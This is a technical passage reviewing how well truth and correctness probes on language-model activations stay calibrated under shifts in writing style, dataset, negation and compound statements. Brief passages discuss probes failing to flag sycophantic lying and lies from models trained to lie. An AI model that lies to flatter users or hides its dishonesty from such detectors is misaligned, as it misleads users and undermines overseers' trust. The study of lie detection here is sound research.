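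Labels used to refit a correction can't also be used to test it. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a study of systems that sort patients' messages by urgency, fitted Platt scaling on development data and found it visibly miscalibrated on real messages from Medicaid patients. The study attributed this to distribution shift, but did not refit because it had planned to use those messages only for testing. A team with 300 labelled messages could fit a correction on half and test it on the rest. But with 150 test cases in ten bins, even perfectly calibrated scores would have an expected ECE of about 0.08, so the test could detect only fairly large errors.

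## New subjects, writing styles and datasets

A probe trained on one set of questions may be used to score questions on another subject, in another style or from another source. These changes tend to occur together, often with a change in the base rate, so it is hard to tell what caused a drop in performance. Mishra and colleagues separated subject, style and source for medical exam questions. They measured ranking for all three changes but calibration only for the change in style.

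### The same medical facts in four styles

One dataset pairs each of 500 questions from MedQA, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam, with its right answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair as textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and colloquial writing. For example, a question about heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note.

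Mishra and colleagues gave four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each question-and-answer pair and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained logistic regression probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, so the base rate was 50 percent in training and in every test, and prior correction would have changed nothing.

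| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | ECE | Share of scores above 0.5, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 70% | 0.22 | 45–50% |
| Patient | 0.73 | 64% | 0.28 | 37–72% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 62% | 0.32 | 15–32% |
| Clinical note | 0.63 | 57% | 0.34 | 8–79% |

The first three measures are averages over the four models. The shares in the last column follow from the accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of each model's probe.

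The ECE was 0.22 on textbook questions, before any change of style. The probes had at least 2,304 weights and only 800 training examples, so they could probably separate the training data perfectly and learn to give scores close to 0 and 1. If every score were 0 or 1, the ECE would equal the error rate. It was between 74 and 83 percent of the error rate in all four styles, so much of the increase in ECE could come from the probes making more mistakes while remaining as overconfident as before.

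Each probe's scores also shifted up or down as a group. Half of the answers in every test were correct, but on clinical notes the probe for Gemma-3-4B scored only 15 of 200 answers above 0.5, while the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored about 158 above 0.5. On colloquial questions, the scores were too low for all four models. EM would incorrectly treat these shifts as changes in the base rate.

For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off with the best balance of errors was 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.97 on patient questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial questions. For Gemma-2-2B, the best cut-off was 0.98 even on textbook questions. The differences between styles exaggerate the shift, because a small change in ranking can move the best cut-off a long way when most scores are near 0 or 1. Using the test labels to choose the best cut-off for each style raised average accuracy from 57 to 62 percent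 on clinical notes, but also raised it to 73 percent on textbook questions, so most of the accuracy lost on clinical notes was due to worse ranking.

Platt scaling lowered the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, with both figures measured on the half of the test items not used to fit the corrections. Mishra and colleagues describe fitting the corrections on textbook items and then running the same protocol on every style, so it is unclear whether each style got its own correction. The results look more like a single correction fitted on textbook items. After isotonic regression, the ECE was 0.09 on textbook questions but 0.32 on patient questions and 0.31 on colloquial ones, whereas a curve refitted to each style should have done about equally well on all of them. Platt scaling showed a milder version of the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.09 on textbook questions and 0.14 to 0.17 on the other styles.

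If that reading is right, a correction fitted on textbook questions removed about 60 percent of the error in the other styles. This is plausible because the probes were overconfident in every style, so pulling their scores towards 0.5 would help in all of them. The correction would not undo the shifts in scores, which went in different directions for different models and styles. The corrected ECE of 0.09 on textbook questions is no higher than a perfectly calibrated probe could get with 100 test items.

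Some errors could not be corrected. On one statistics question about p-values, the probe for Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which is less confident, but the wrong answer still scored higher. On patient questions, many of the most confident errors were plausible answers that didn't fit the case, such as an explanation of rheumatoid arthritis for a patient with osteoarthritis.

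Balanced tests don't show how style affects the model's own accuracy. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) asked models questions in English, in Hindi and in a synthetic mixture of the two. Correctness probes trained on the English answers ranked the mixed-language answers well, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.94. But the share of right answers dropped from 86 to 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 61 percent to less than 1 percent for Mistral-7B. Singh did not measure calibration. The probes weighted the two classes equally, so their scores suit a base rate of 50 percent. Under pure label shift, a Mistral answer with a score of 0.9 would have at most about an 8 percent chance of being right.

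Singh graded answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. A correct answer in the wrong language would count as wrong, so a probe could rank answers well by detecting their language rather than their correctness.

### Three explanations and their reliability diagrams

The simplest explanation for a failure under shift is that the average activation moves while the direction that separates true from false stays the same, which shifts all the logits by the same amount. Another possibility is that the separating direction rotates, so the probe's weights capture only part of the difference between the classes. Finally, the probe may have learned a cue, such as answer length, that correlated with truth in its training data but not in the new data.

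Suppose half the statements are true and the probe's logits follow normal distributions with a variance of 2, centred on 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The scores are then calibrated. The table shows the share of statements that are true at each of three scores after different changes.

| Change | AUROC | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
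| All logits rise by 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Classes are 40% as far apart | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Same distance, but reversed | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

When the average activation shifts, the points in the reliability diagram all move to the same side of the diagonal. On the logit scale, the slope is still 1 and only the intercept is wrong, so adding a constant to the logits fully recalibrates the scores. When the direction that separates true from false statements rotates, the curve flattens, and with enough rotation it slopes downwards. Platt scaling with new labels can recalibrate the scores in this case, but it can't restore the probe's lost ability to rank true statements above false ones.

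A cue that no longer predicts truth is harder to detect. Suppose the probe adds 1 to the logits of long answers and subtracts 1 from those of short ones, but length has nothing to do with truth on the new data. Among answers with a score of 0.5, only 27 percent of the long ones are right, compared with 73 percent of the short ones. If equal numbers of long and short answers have that score, the errors cancel there in a diagram of all the answers, as they did for the questions about capitals and rivers.

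Retraining the probe on the new data helps tell these cases apart. If the direction has rotated, the new probe should do about as well as the old one did on the original data. If the activations carry less information about truth, or if the old probe relied on a cue that is now missing, the new probe will do worse. Good performance from the new probe doesn't prove that the direction rotated, however, since the probe may rely on cues specific to the new dataset.

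Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on each style. On patient questions, this raised the AUROC from the textbook probe's 0.73 to 0.79, slightly above the 0.78 that the textbook probe reached on textbook questions. On clinical notes, it raised the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.68, recovering about a third of the loss relative to textbook questions. Most of the remaining loss seems to occur because no linear probe can separate right and wrong answers as well from the activations on clinical notes.

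Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested truth probes on statements altered by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French or Spanish. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered set, so any drop in performance could not be due to a direction or constant carried over from the original data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, and the AUROC fell as the text became harder for the model to predict. Translation also reduced the AUROC, even though the translated text was hardly any harder to predict.

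On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the AUROC fell at a similar rate when Haller and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. So a model can answer a question correctly in its usual form while its activations give a much weaker signal for an altered version. The study measured only ranking. If an old probe's direction is still right but the signal along it weakens, its scores should become overconfident and its reliability diagram should flatten, as it does under rotation.

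### New subjects and new datasets

Changing the medical specialty had little effect on ranking. Mishra and colleagues sorted 351 of the questions into 15 specialties, trained probes on seven and tested them on the other eight. Across five random splits of the specialties, the average AUROC was 0.78 on held-out questions from the training specialties and 0.75 on questions from the other eight.

The specialties differed more, with AUROCs ranging from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. This could matter for calibration even though the average drop was small, because a scale that is right for all specialties together could give probabilities that are too extreme for rheumatology and not extreme enough for nephrology.

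AUROC dropped more on new datasets. Without retraining, it was 0.12 lower on MMLU's medical questions and 0.21 lower, at 0.56, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. If the logits are roughly normal, perfectly calibrated scores with an AUROC of 0.56 would nearly all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 on balanced data. Correcting the scores could remove the false confidence, but they would still carry little information.

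The comparison between style and dataset depends partly on how the researchers chose the layer. For each style, they used the layer with the highest AUROC on the test data, and the average drop was about 0.10. For new datasets, they kept the layer that worked best on textbook questions. When they applied this stricter rule to styles, the average drop was 0.16, which is larger than the drop on MMLU. A user with no labelled examples of the new style would have to use the stricter rule.

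Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of shifts in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes with the ProbeDrift framework, which keeps the number of training examples fixed while the training data become less like the test data. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), tracks how the average quality of the remaining answers changes as a user discards the least certain ones. It is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures only how well the probes rank answers.

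The figures below are for a small neural network, like Azaria and Mitchell's, trained on activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The short answers came from three question-answering datasets, and the long ones from a biomedical question set and two news summarization sets.

| Training data | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
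| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The last row uses sequence probability, the probability that the model gives to its whole answer, which requires no training. On short answers, the probe beat it only when the training and test data came from the same dataset. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe did worse even on its own dataset, with a PRR of 0.58 compared with 0.64 for sequence probability, and its PRR was between 0.11 and 0.35 on other datasets. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, but the probes were not much better under shift.

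With both models, training on several datasets from a different task worked better for short answers than training on one dataset from the same task. Variety in the training data may therefore matter more than similarity to the test task, although changing the task also changes the subject, difficulty and answer length.

The results for long answers also depend on how the answers are graded. The table uses AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference. When a language model graded the test answers instead, the PRRs for long answers under shift were between 0.08 and 0.14. These are still poor, but the probes were trained on AlignScore grades, and some of the apparent failure came from differences between the two grading methods.

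The choice of layer mattered much more under shift than on familiar data. In a smaller comparison averaged over both models, a probe on the middle layer had a PRR of 0.58 on its own dataset and 0.25 on a different task, while a probe on the last layer had 0.52 and −0.05. Averaging the activations over the whole answer, instead of using only its last token, made almost no difference on familiar data but raised the PRR on a different task from 0.09 to 0.25.

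Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes could be considerably less robust than small neural networks, depending on the training method, so the table may overstate how well linear probes do. But linear probes still did well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two seemed to have changed. A new constant can't correct this kind of change, which is called concept shift.

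### When the direction changes

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For eight models, they tested the probes on two sets of multiple-choice questions, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, and on the fact-checking set FEVER. The average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA. Probes trained on each of the other datasets usually did well on that same dataset, which suggests that the activations still contain information about truth but represent it along a different direction.

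Cho and colleagues' clearest example is HaluEval, a set of true and hallucinated answers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, but a new probe reached 0.99. The cosine between the old and new weight vectors had an absolute value of only 0.08, so the vectors were nearly at right angles. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is present but lies in a different direction. However, unrelated directions should give an AUROC near 0.5, well above 0.18.

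A different way of measuring the angle can explain this. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two weight vectors using the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

This is the correlation between the two probes' logits on the test data. The ordinary cosine gives all directions equal weight, but activations vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Two probe vectors can therefore be almost at right angles and still produce strongly correlated logits, positively or negatively, because they agree or disagree in the few directions where activations vary most.

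Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and with several kinds of lying. Across pairs of datasets, their measure explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because a probe trained on the test domain ranked its statements almost perfectly, and another probe whose logits correlate with that probe's will also rank them well. Training the comparison probe requires labels from the new domain, and a user who has those labels could measure AUROC directly.

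The measure also contains no information about calibration, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the logits or on the constant.

Probes for each of the five ordinary kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but had AUROCs of about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. In the other kind, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements are labelled as lies. These labels explain part of the failure, because a probe that follows literal truth should rank those statements in the opposite order to the labels.

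### What the probe may have learned instead of truth

Cues such as answer length also seem to affect probe performance on the medical data. When Claude rewrote the answers, it tended to make right ones longer than wrong ones. Word count alone gave AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten questions, but only 0.52 on the original MedQA answers. A probe trained and tested on those original answers had an average AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for textbook rewrites.

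Mishra and colleagues reasonably take the AUROC of 0.65 as evidence that the probe detects more than length. But the textbook probe reached almost exactly the same AUROC on MMLU, so much of the 0.12 drop there could come from losing whatever the rewriting had added, rather than from a new truth direction.

Their experiments on MedMCQA support the same conclusion. When Claude turned 100 short questions into longer case descriptions without changing the answers, the AUROC stayed at 0.56. When it rewrote the answers too, the textbook probe reached 0.73 without retraining. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the AUROC was low because MedMCQA has unusually tempting wrong answers. The form of the answers seems at least as likely a cause, since the rewriting was supposed to preserve what each answer claimed. Rewriting could have added a length cue or made the activations more like those in training,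 and the experiment can't separate the two.

HaluEval may have a similar problem. An AUROC of 0.99 is high enough to suspect that its true and hallucinated answers differ in some obvious way besides truth. If the same difference is reversed in TruthfulQA, a probe trained on TruthfulQA would rank HaluEval's hallucinated answers above its true ones.

Methods for predicting whether a computer program works can rely on the difficulty of the problem. Campos and colleagues had two models write up to ten programs for each problem, and trained probes on one programming language and tested them on another. Under this shift, the average AUROC of their methods ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 for all programs together, but only from 0.58 to 0.64 for pairs of programs written for the same problem, because the methods mostly recognized problems that the model tends to fail.

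A probe that gave every program its problem's true success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help choose between ten attempts at the same problem. It could also lose its calibration in a new language. On largely the same problems, 42 percent of Qwen3-Coder-30B's Python programs passed the tests, compared with 24 percent of its C++ programs, so scores that reflected how hard each problem was in Python would be too high for C++. Campos and colleagues measured only AUROC, not calibration, so we don't know whether this happened.

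Probes that predict whether the model's own verdict on a program is right transferred worse between benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC fell from 0.70 on LiveCodeBench, which has programming contest problems, to 0.48 on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. Between programming languages, it fell from 0.76 to 0.67. A probe limited to six dimensions that control the model's verdict kept an AUROC of 0.73 between languages. The researchers found these dimensions by copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the verdict changed. Limiting the probe this way did not help with their other model, gpt-oss-20b, or with predicting whether programs work.

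### Training on many datasets

Training a probe on several datasets should help if a single dataset gives it a poor direction or a misleading cue, because a cue has to work on all of them to be useful. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82 percent accurate on that dataset and 54 percent accurate on others. After training on more than 40 datasets, accuracy was about 70 percent on kinds of task absent from the training data. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and ten examples per dataset were enough for good results.

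Accuracy depends on both how well a probe ranks statements and where the cut-off is. Liu and colleagues used a fixed cut-off at a logit of zero, with no constant term. The TruthfulQA probe's accuracy of 54 percent could therefore mean that it ranked the new statements almost at random, or that it ranked them well but put nearly all of them on one side of zero.

Cho and colleagues measured ranking with AUROC, which a badly placed cut-off cannot affect. They trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on a dataset they had left out. Average AUROC rose from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but by at most 0.05 for three older GPT-2 models. Ying and colleagues got strong ranking on every kind of truth and lying when they trained on all of them, but that test included no unfamiliar domain. Their result shows that a shared direction exists, but not that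 a probe would find it without examples of sycophantic lying.

Training on more varied data doesn't always improve a probe's average AUROC. When Mishra and colleagues trained on all four medical styles, AUROC on the three styles other than textbook rose by an average of 0.06. But a probe trained only on patient questions had the same average AUROC across all four styles, 0.73.

None of these experiments measured the calibration of a probe trained on many datasets. Such training might improve calibration. If a direction gives much higher logits on one dataset than on another, no single constant b fits both, so training will favour directions that give similar logits across datasets. But training on many datasets can also make calibration worse when their base rates differ. If 80 percent of the answers in one dataset are right and 20 percent in another, the probe can lower its training loss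 by detecting which dataset an answer came from, and that information is useless or misleading on a third dataset.

Balancing each dataset separately would remove that incentive, but the scores would then suit a base rate of 50 percent. A researcher could then hold out each dataset in turn and measure the intercept and slope on it. If the slopes stay near 1 while the intercepts vary, a few labels from each new source would be enough to set the intercept. If the slopes vary too, each new source needs enough labels to refit both. Where the slope is near zero, no correction will make the probe useful.

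## Negated and compound statements

If someone negates a statement or joins it to another one, the truth of the result follows from the truth of the parts. This allows a check on a probe that needs no labels. Scores that are probabilities should roughly satisfy three constraints:

- The scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1.
- The score for "A and B" is no higher than the lower of the scores for A and B.
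- The score for "A or B" is no lower than the higher of the two.

*NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, measures violations of the first constraint with complementarity error, the average of |p⁺ + p⁻ − 1|, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the positive and negated wordings. The benchmark applies this measure to models that judge images, but the measure works equally well for probes.

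A probe's scores for a statement and its negation can add up to 1 without being calibrated. If the calibrated scores are 0.8 and 0.2, doubling the logits gives 0.94 and 0.06, which still add up to 1 but are overconfident. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a more extreme case with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. On the last layer of LLaMA-30B, their probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. The sums were close to 1, but only about half the statements of each kind were true, so the probe's ECE must have been above 0.4. Its accuracy was 55 percent, and it had mostly learned to detect negation.

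They also argue that coherence alone, however strict, cannot distinguish truth from other properties. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1, so a probe for the first property would pass the same test.

A probe can be calibrated without satisfying the probability constraints for every statement, such as the constraint that the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Suppose a probe gives calibrated scores of 0.9 or 0.1 to affirmative statements, in equal numbers. It can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones, so it gives them all 0.5, and half of them are true. The ECE is zero, but the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1.4 or 0.6. Calibration within the affirmative and negated groups only guarantees that the two groups' average scores add up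 to 1.

A user could repair these pairs by averaging each score with 1 minus the score of the opposite statement, which turns 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.7 and 0.3. This makes the scores coherent and improves the Brier score, because the sum of the pair's squared errors falls by 0.08 whichever statement is true. But 90 percent of the statements that now score 0.7 are true, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 and the new scores need recalibrating.

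### How a probe mixes truth with polarity

A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Marks and Tegmark suggest that activations may contain both a truth feature and a "close association" feature, which is high when a sentence mentions closely associated things, such as Beijing and China. The two features are positively correlated in affirmative statements about cities but negatively correlated in negated ones. For example, "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but mentions both.

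Training a probe only on affirmative statements does not determine how much weight it puts on each feature. Suppose each feature adds a fixed amount to the logit when it is high and subtracts the same amount when it is low, and the two amounts sum to 4. Every such probe assigns a probability of 0.98 to true affirmative statements and 0.02 to false ones. On negated statements, half of them true, the results depend on how the probe divides the 4 between the features.

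| Logit from truth | Logit from association | Score if true | Score if false | AUROC | ECE | Complementarity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the last row, negation makes the probe confidently wrong. The association feature doesn't have to be very strong for this to happen. In a difference-of-means probe, each feature's share of the logit is proportional to the square of how far it moves the activations, so a feature that moves them 1.7 times as far as another gets three times the share. The middle row has an ECE of zero because the probe gives every negated statement 0.5 and half of them are true. Both the AUROC and the complementarity error show the problem, but only the complementarity error works without labels.

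Marks and Tegmark found all three patterns in different layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are at right angles in somewhat later layers and align in layers after that. The row of the table that a probe falls into can therefore depend on the choice of layer.

The probability a model assigns to a statement behaves much like the association between the statement's terms. For LLaMA-2-70B, log probability has a correlation of 0.85 with truth for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

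### The failure on negations and its explanation

Levinstein and Herrmann started the debate about negation by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA-30B. They trained the probes on affirmative statements from several subjects and tested them on a subject left out of training. At the three late layers they tried, accuracy was 81–83 percent on scientific facts but 37–41 percent on negated ones. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77 percent to 43–56 percent when the statements were negated.

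These results are accuracies, but an accuracy far below 50 percent also implies miscalibration. With a cut-off of 0.5, calibrated scores are right at least half the time, and the ECE can't be smaller than 0.5 minus the accuracy. For the worst probes on negated facts, this minimum is about 0.13, ignoring sampling error. The actual ECE could be much higher, but Levinstein and Herrmann drew calibration curves only for the affirmative facts.

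Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions in the activations. They studied LLaMA-3-8B and three other models, using statements on six topics, and approximated each activation vector as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic and polarity, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The structure is the same as in the two-feature example, with t_P in place of association.

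The directions t_G and t_P were learned from five topics and tested on statements from the sixth, after centring each set of statements on its own average. t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements but wrong for nearly all negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions.

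True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along t_G. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the model treats comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated. The result would also fit the association account, since no two numbers are associated the way Paris and France are.

### What training on both polarities repairs

If half the training statements are negated, t_P no longer predicts truth on average, and the probe has to rely on t_G. Bürger and colleagues trained logistic regression on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and got 94.5 percent accuracy on unseen topics. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies to their affirmative data, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

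The amount of negated data may explain much of the difference. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, about 3 percent of the total. In the case shown in the last row of the table above, a difference-of-means probe would need more than a third of its training statements to be negated before it ranked negations correctly. The two studies also used different models and kinds of probe, and Levinstein and Herrmann used activations from much later layers.

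Training on both affirmative and negated statements corrects the direction of the weight vector, but the scale can still be wrong. Bürger and colleagues found that the two types of statement need slightly different constants, so their method estimates polarity from the activations and gives it a weight in the final logistic regression. This is harmless when the data are balanced. But if 80 percent of the affirmative training statements are true, only 20 percent of their negations are, and the probe can learn to treat the word "not" as evidence of falsehood.

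The squared projection of the activations onto t_G was also roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so doubling a statement's length would shrink its logit by about 30 percent and turn a score of 0.90 into 0.83. If the noise in the logit shrinks as much as the signal, long statements get scores that are too close to 0.5. If only the signal shrinks, their scores are too extreme. Bürger and colleagues correct for length by multiplying the projection by the square root of the number of tokens, but they describe this as a rough fix based on noisy data.

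### Larger models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure on negations comes more from the language model than from the probe. They compared logistic regression, a difference-of-means probe, a small neural network and a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin. They applied Platt scaling to the support vector machine's output. They trained each probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested it on the negations of those statements. A probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5.

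| Model | Topics passed out of six, base version | Topics passed, chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |

The four probes differed little from the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, which supports their argument. The trend is also consistent with Marks and Tegmark's proposal that larger models represent truth more generally.

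But an AUROC above 0.5 is a very weak test, since random scores would pass it on three of the six topics on average. The smallest topic has only 164 statements, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.045 there, and 0.54 would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also doesn't measure calibration.

Scale may not solve the problem in general either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Activation probes improved with model capability when a prompt induced the lie, but did much worse on models trained to lie. These results concern classification, not calibration.

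### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Joining statements changes the base rate of truth, even if the probe works well on compounds. If two independent statements are each true half the time, "A and B" is true 25 percent of the time and "A or B" 75 percent. For a probe calibrated on balanced data, prior correction multiplies the odds by 1/3 for the conjunction and by 3 for the disjunction. A score of 0.8 then becomes 0.57 or 0.92. The corrections grow quickly as more claims are joined.

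| Number of claims | All joined by "and": share true | 0.8 becomes | All joined by "or": share true | 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.57 | 75% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.36 | 87.5% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.11 | 96.9% | 0.99 |

These corrections assume pure label shift, which is unlikely here. Two thirds of the false two-part conjunctions contain one true claim, so their activations are probably closer to those of true statements than the activations of simple false statements are. In that case, even 0.57 would be too high.

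The standard test sets can't show the base-rate effect because their builders balanced true and false compound statements. For conjunctions, Bürger and colleagues followed Marks and Tegmark in making each claim true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 percent, so that half the conjunctions are true. They balanced the disjunctions as well.

After training on simple affirmative and negated statements, the paper's own method was right 75.1 percent of the time on these sets, logistic regression 70.2 percent and CCS 69.7 percent. A probe could do as well while ignoring "and" and "or". If it judged only the last claim, and did so perfectly, it would be right about all the true conjunctions and 59 percent of the false ones, for an accuracy of 79 percent. In most of the disjunction sets, a true disjunction has exactly one true claim, which is equally likely to come first or last, so the probe's accuracy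 would be 75 percent.

This imaginary probe would have AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.75, well above the threshold that Bao and colleagues set. They trained their four probes on simple statements and tested them on versions of the same compounds, using Llama-3.1-8B. All four exceeded that threshold on conjunctions and disjunctions for every topic, and did better on conjunctions for three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

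A probe can rank compounds perfectly within each type and still be miscalibrated. Suppose a probe's score depends only on how many of the two claims are true, and rises with that number. It ranks the conjunctions perfectly, because true ones have two true claims and false ones have at most one. It also ranks those disjunctions perfectly, because true ones have one true claim and false ones have none. But if it gives 0.5 to every compound with one true claim, all the conjunctions with that score are false and all the disjunctions with that score are true. In an equal mixture of the two sets, about 55 percent of the compounds with that score are true, so a pooled reliability diagram would show almost perfect calibration at 0.5.

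None of these studies reports an ECE for negated or compound statements. Bao and colleagues measured ECE only on question answering and on tasks where the prompt supplies the facts. Measuring it for negated and compound statements would take little compute, since Bürger and colleagues computed activations for about 45,000 statements in under two hours on one graphics card. ECE should be measured separately for each polarity and connective, with varying shares of true claims.

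Until then, it may be safer to split a compound statement and score its parts. If two claims each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true is 0.64 when they are independent, and between 0.6 and 0.8 in any case. This method still requires calibrated scores for the separate claims.

### Premises that come before a statement

Logical relations also hold between separate sentences. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how a premise changes the score of a hypothesis that follows it. One prompt contains the picture description "Four children are playing in some water", a statement that the description is correct or incorrect, and then the hypothesis "The children are wet." These sentences come from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs about pictures that the model can't see. Another dataset, EntailmentBank, has school science questions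 with supporting facts as premises.

They define the premise effect as the hypothesis's score after an affirmed premise minus its score with no premise. Four error scores compare other changes with this effect:

- E1 is the size of the change when random letters replace the premise.
- E2 is the size of the change when an unrelated premise replaces it.
- E3 is how far a negated premise moves the score in the same direction as the affirmed one, which is wrong if the model accepts what the prompt asserts.
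- E4 is the difference between the scores after the affirmed and negated premises, which is wrong if the model relies on its own view of the premise and ignores the assertion.

The sum of E3 and E4 is at least 1 for any one example. The table shows logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, at the layer with the best accuracy. The first three columns of figures are average scores for hypotheses that follow from the premise.

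| Dataset and training | Affirmed premise | Negated premise | No premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI, without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

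For probes trained without premises, random letters changed the score about as much as a real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error. On SNLI, calling a description incorrect still raised the score of the hypothesis that followed from it. For the probe trained without premises, it raised the score slightly more than calling the description correct did. Instruction tuning may help, since in the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the tuned version responded more strongly to whether the prompt affirmed or negated the premise.

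The probabilities in this study have no calibrated scale. Schouten and colleagues rescaled the probes so that their scores without a premise had equal variance, which makes the probes comparable but doesn't match the scores to how often statements are true. They also averaged each score with 1 minus the score for the opposite wording, so the scores for a hypothesis and its negation automatically add up to 1.

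Comparing the average score with the base rate would not reveal these errors either. In the third row, hypotheses that contradict a negated premise score 0.28 on average, almost as far below 0.5 as the entailed ones are above it. With equal numbers of each, the average stays at about 0.5. A calibration test would require knowing how often each hypothesis is true when the description is wrong, but the SNLI labels record only what follows if the description is right.

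## Multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended questions

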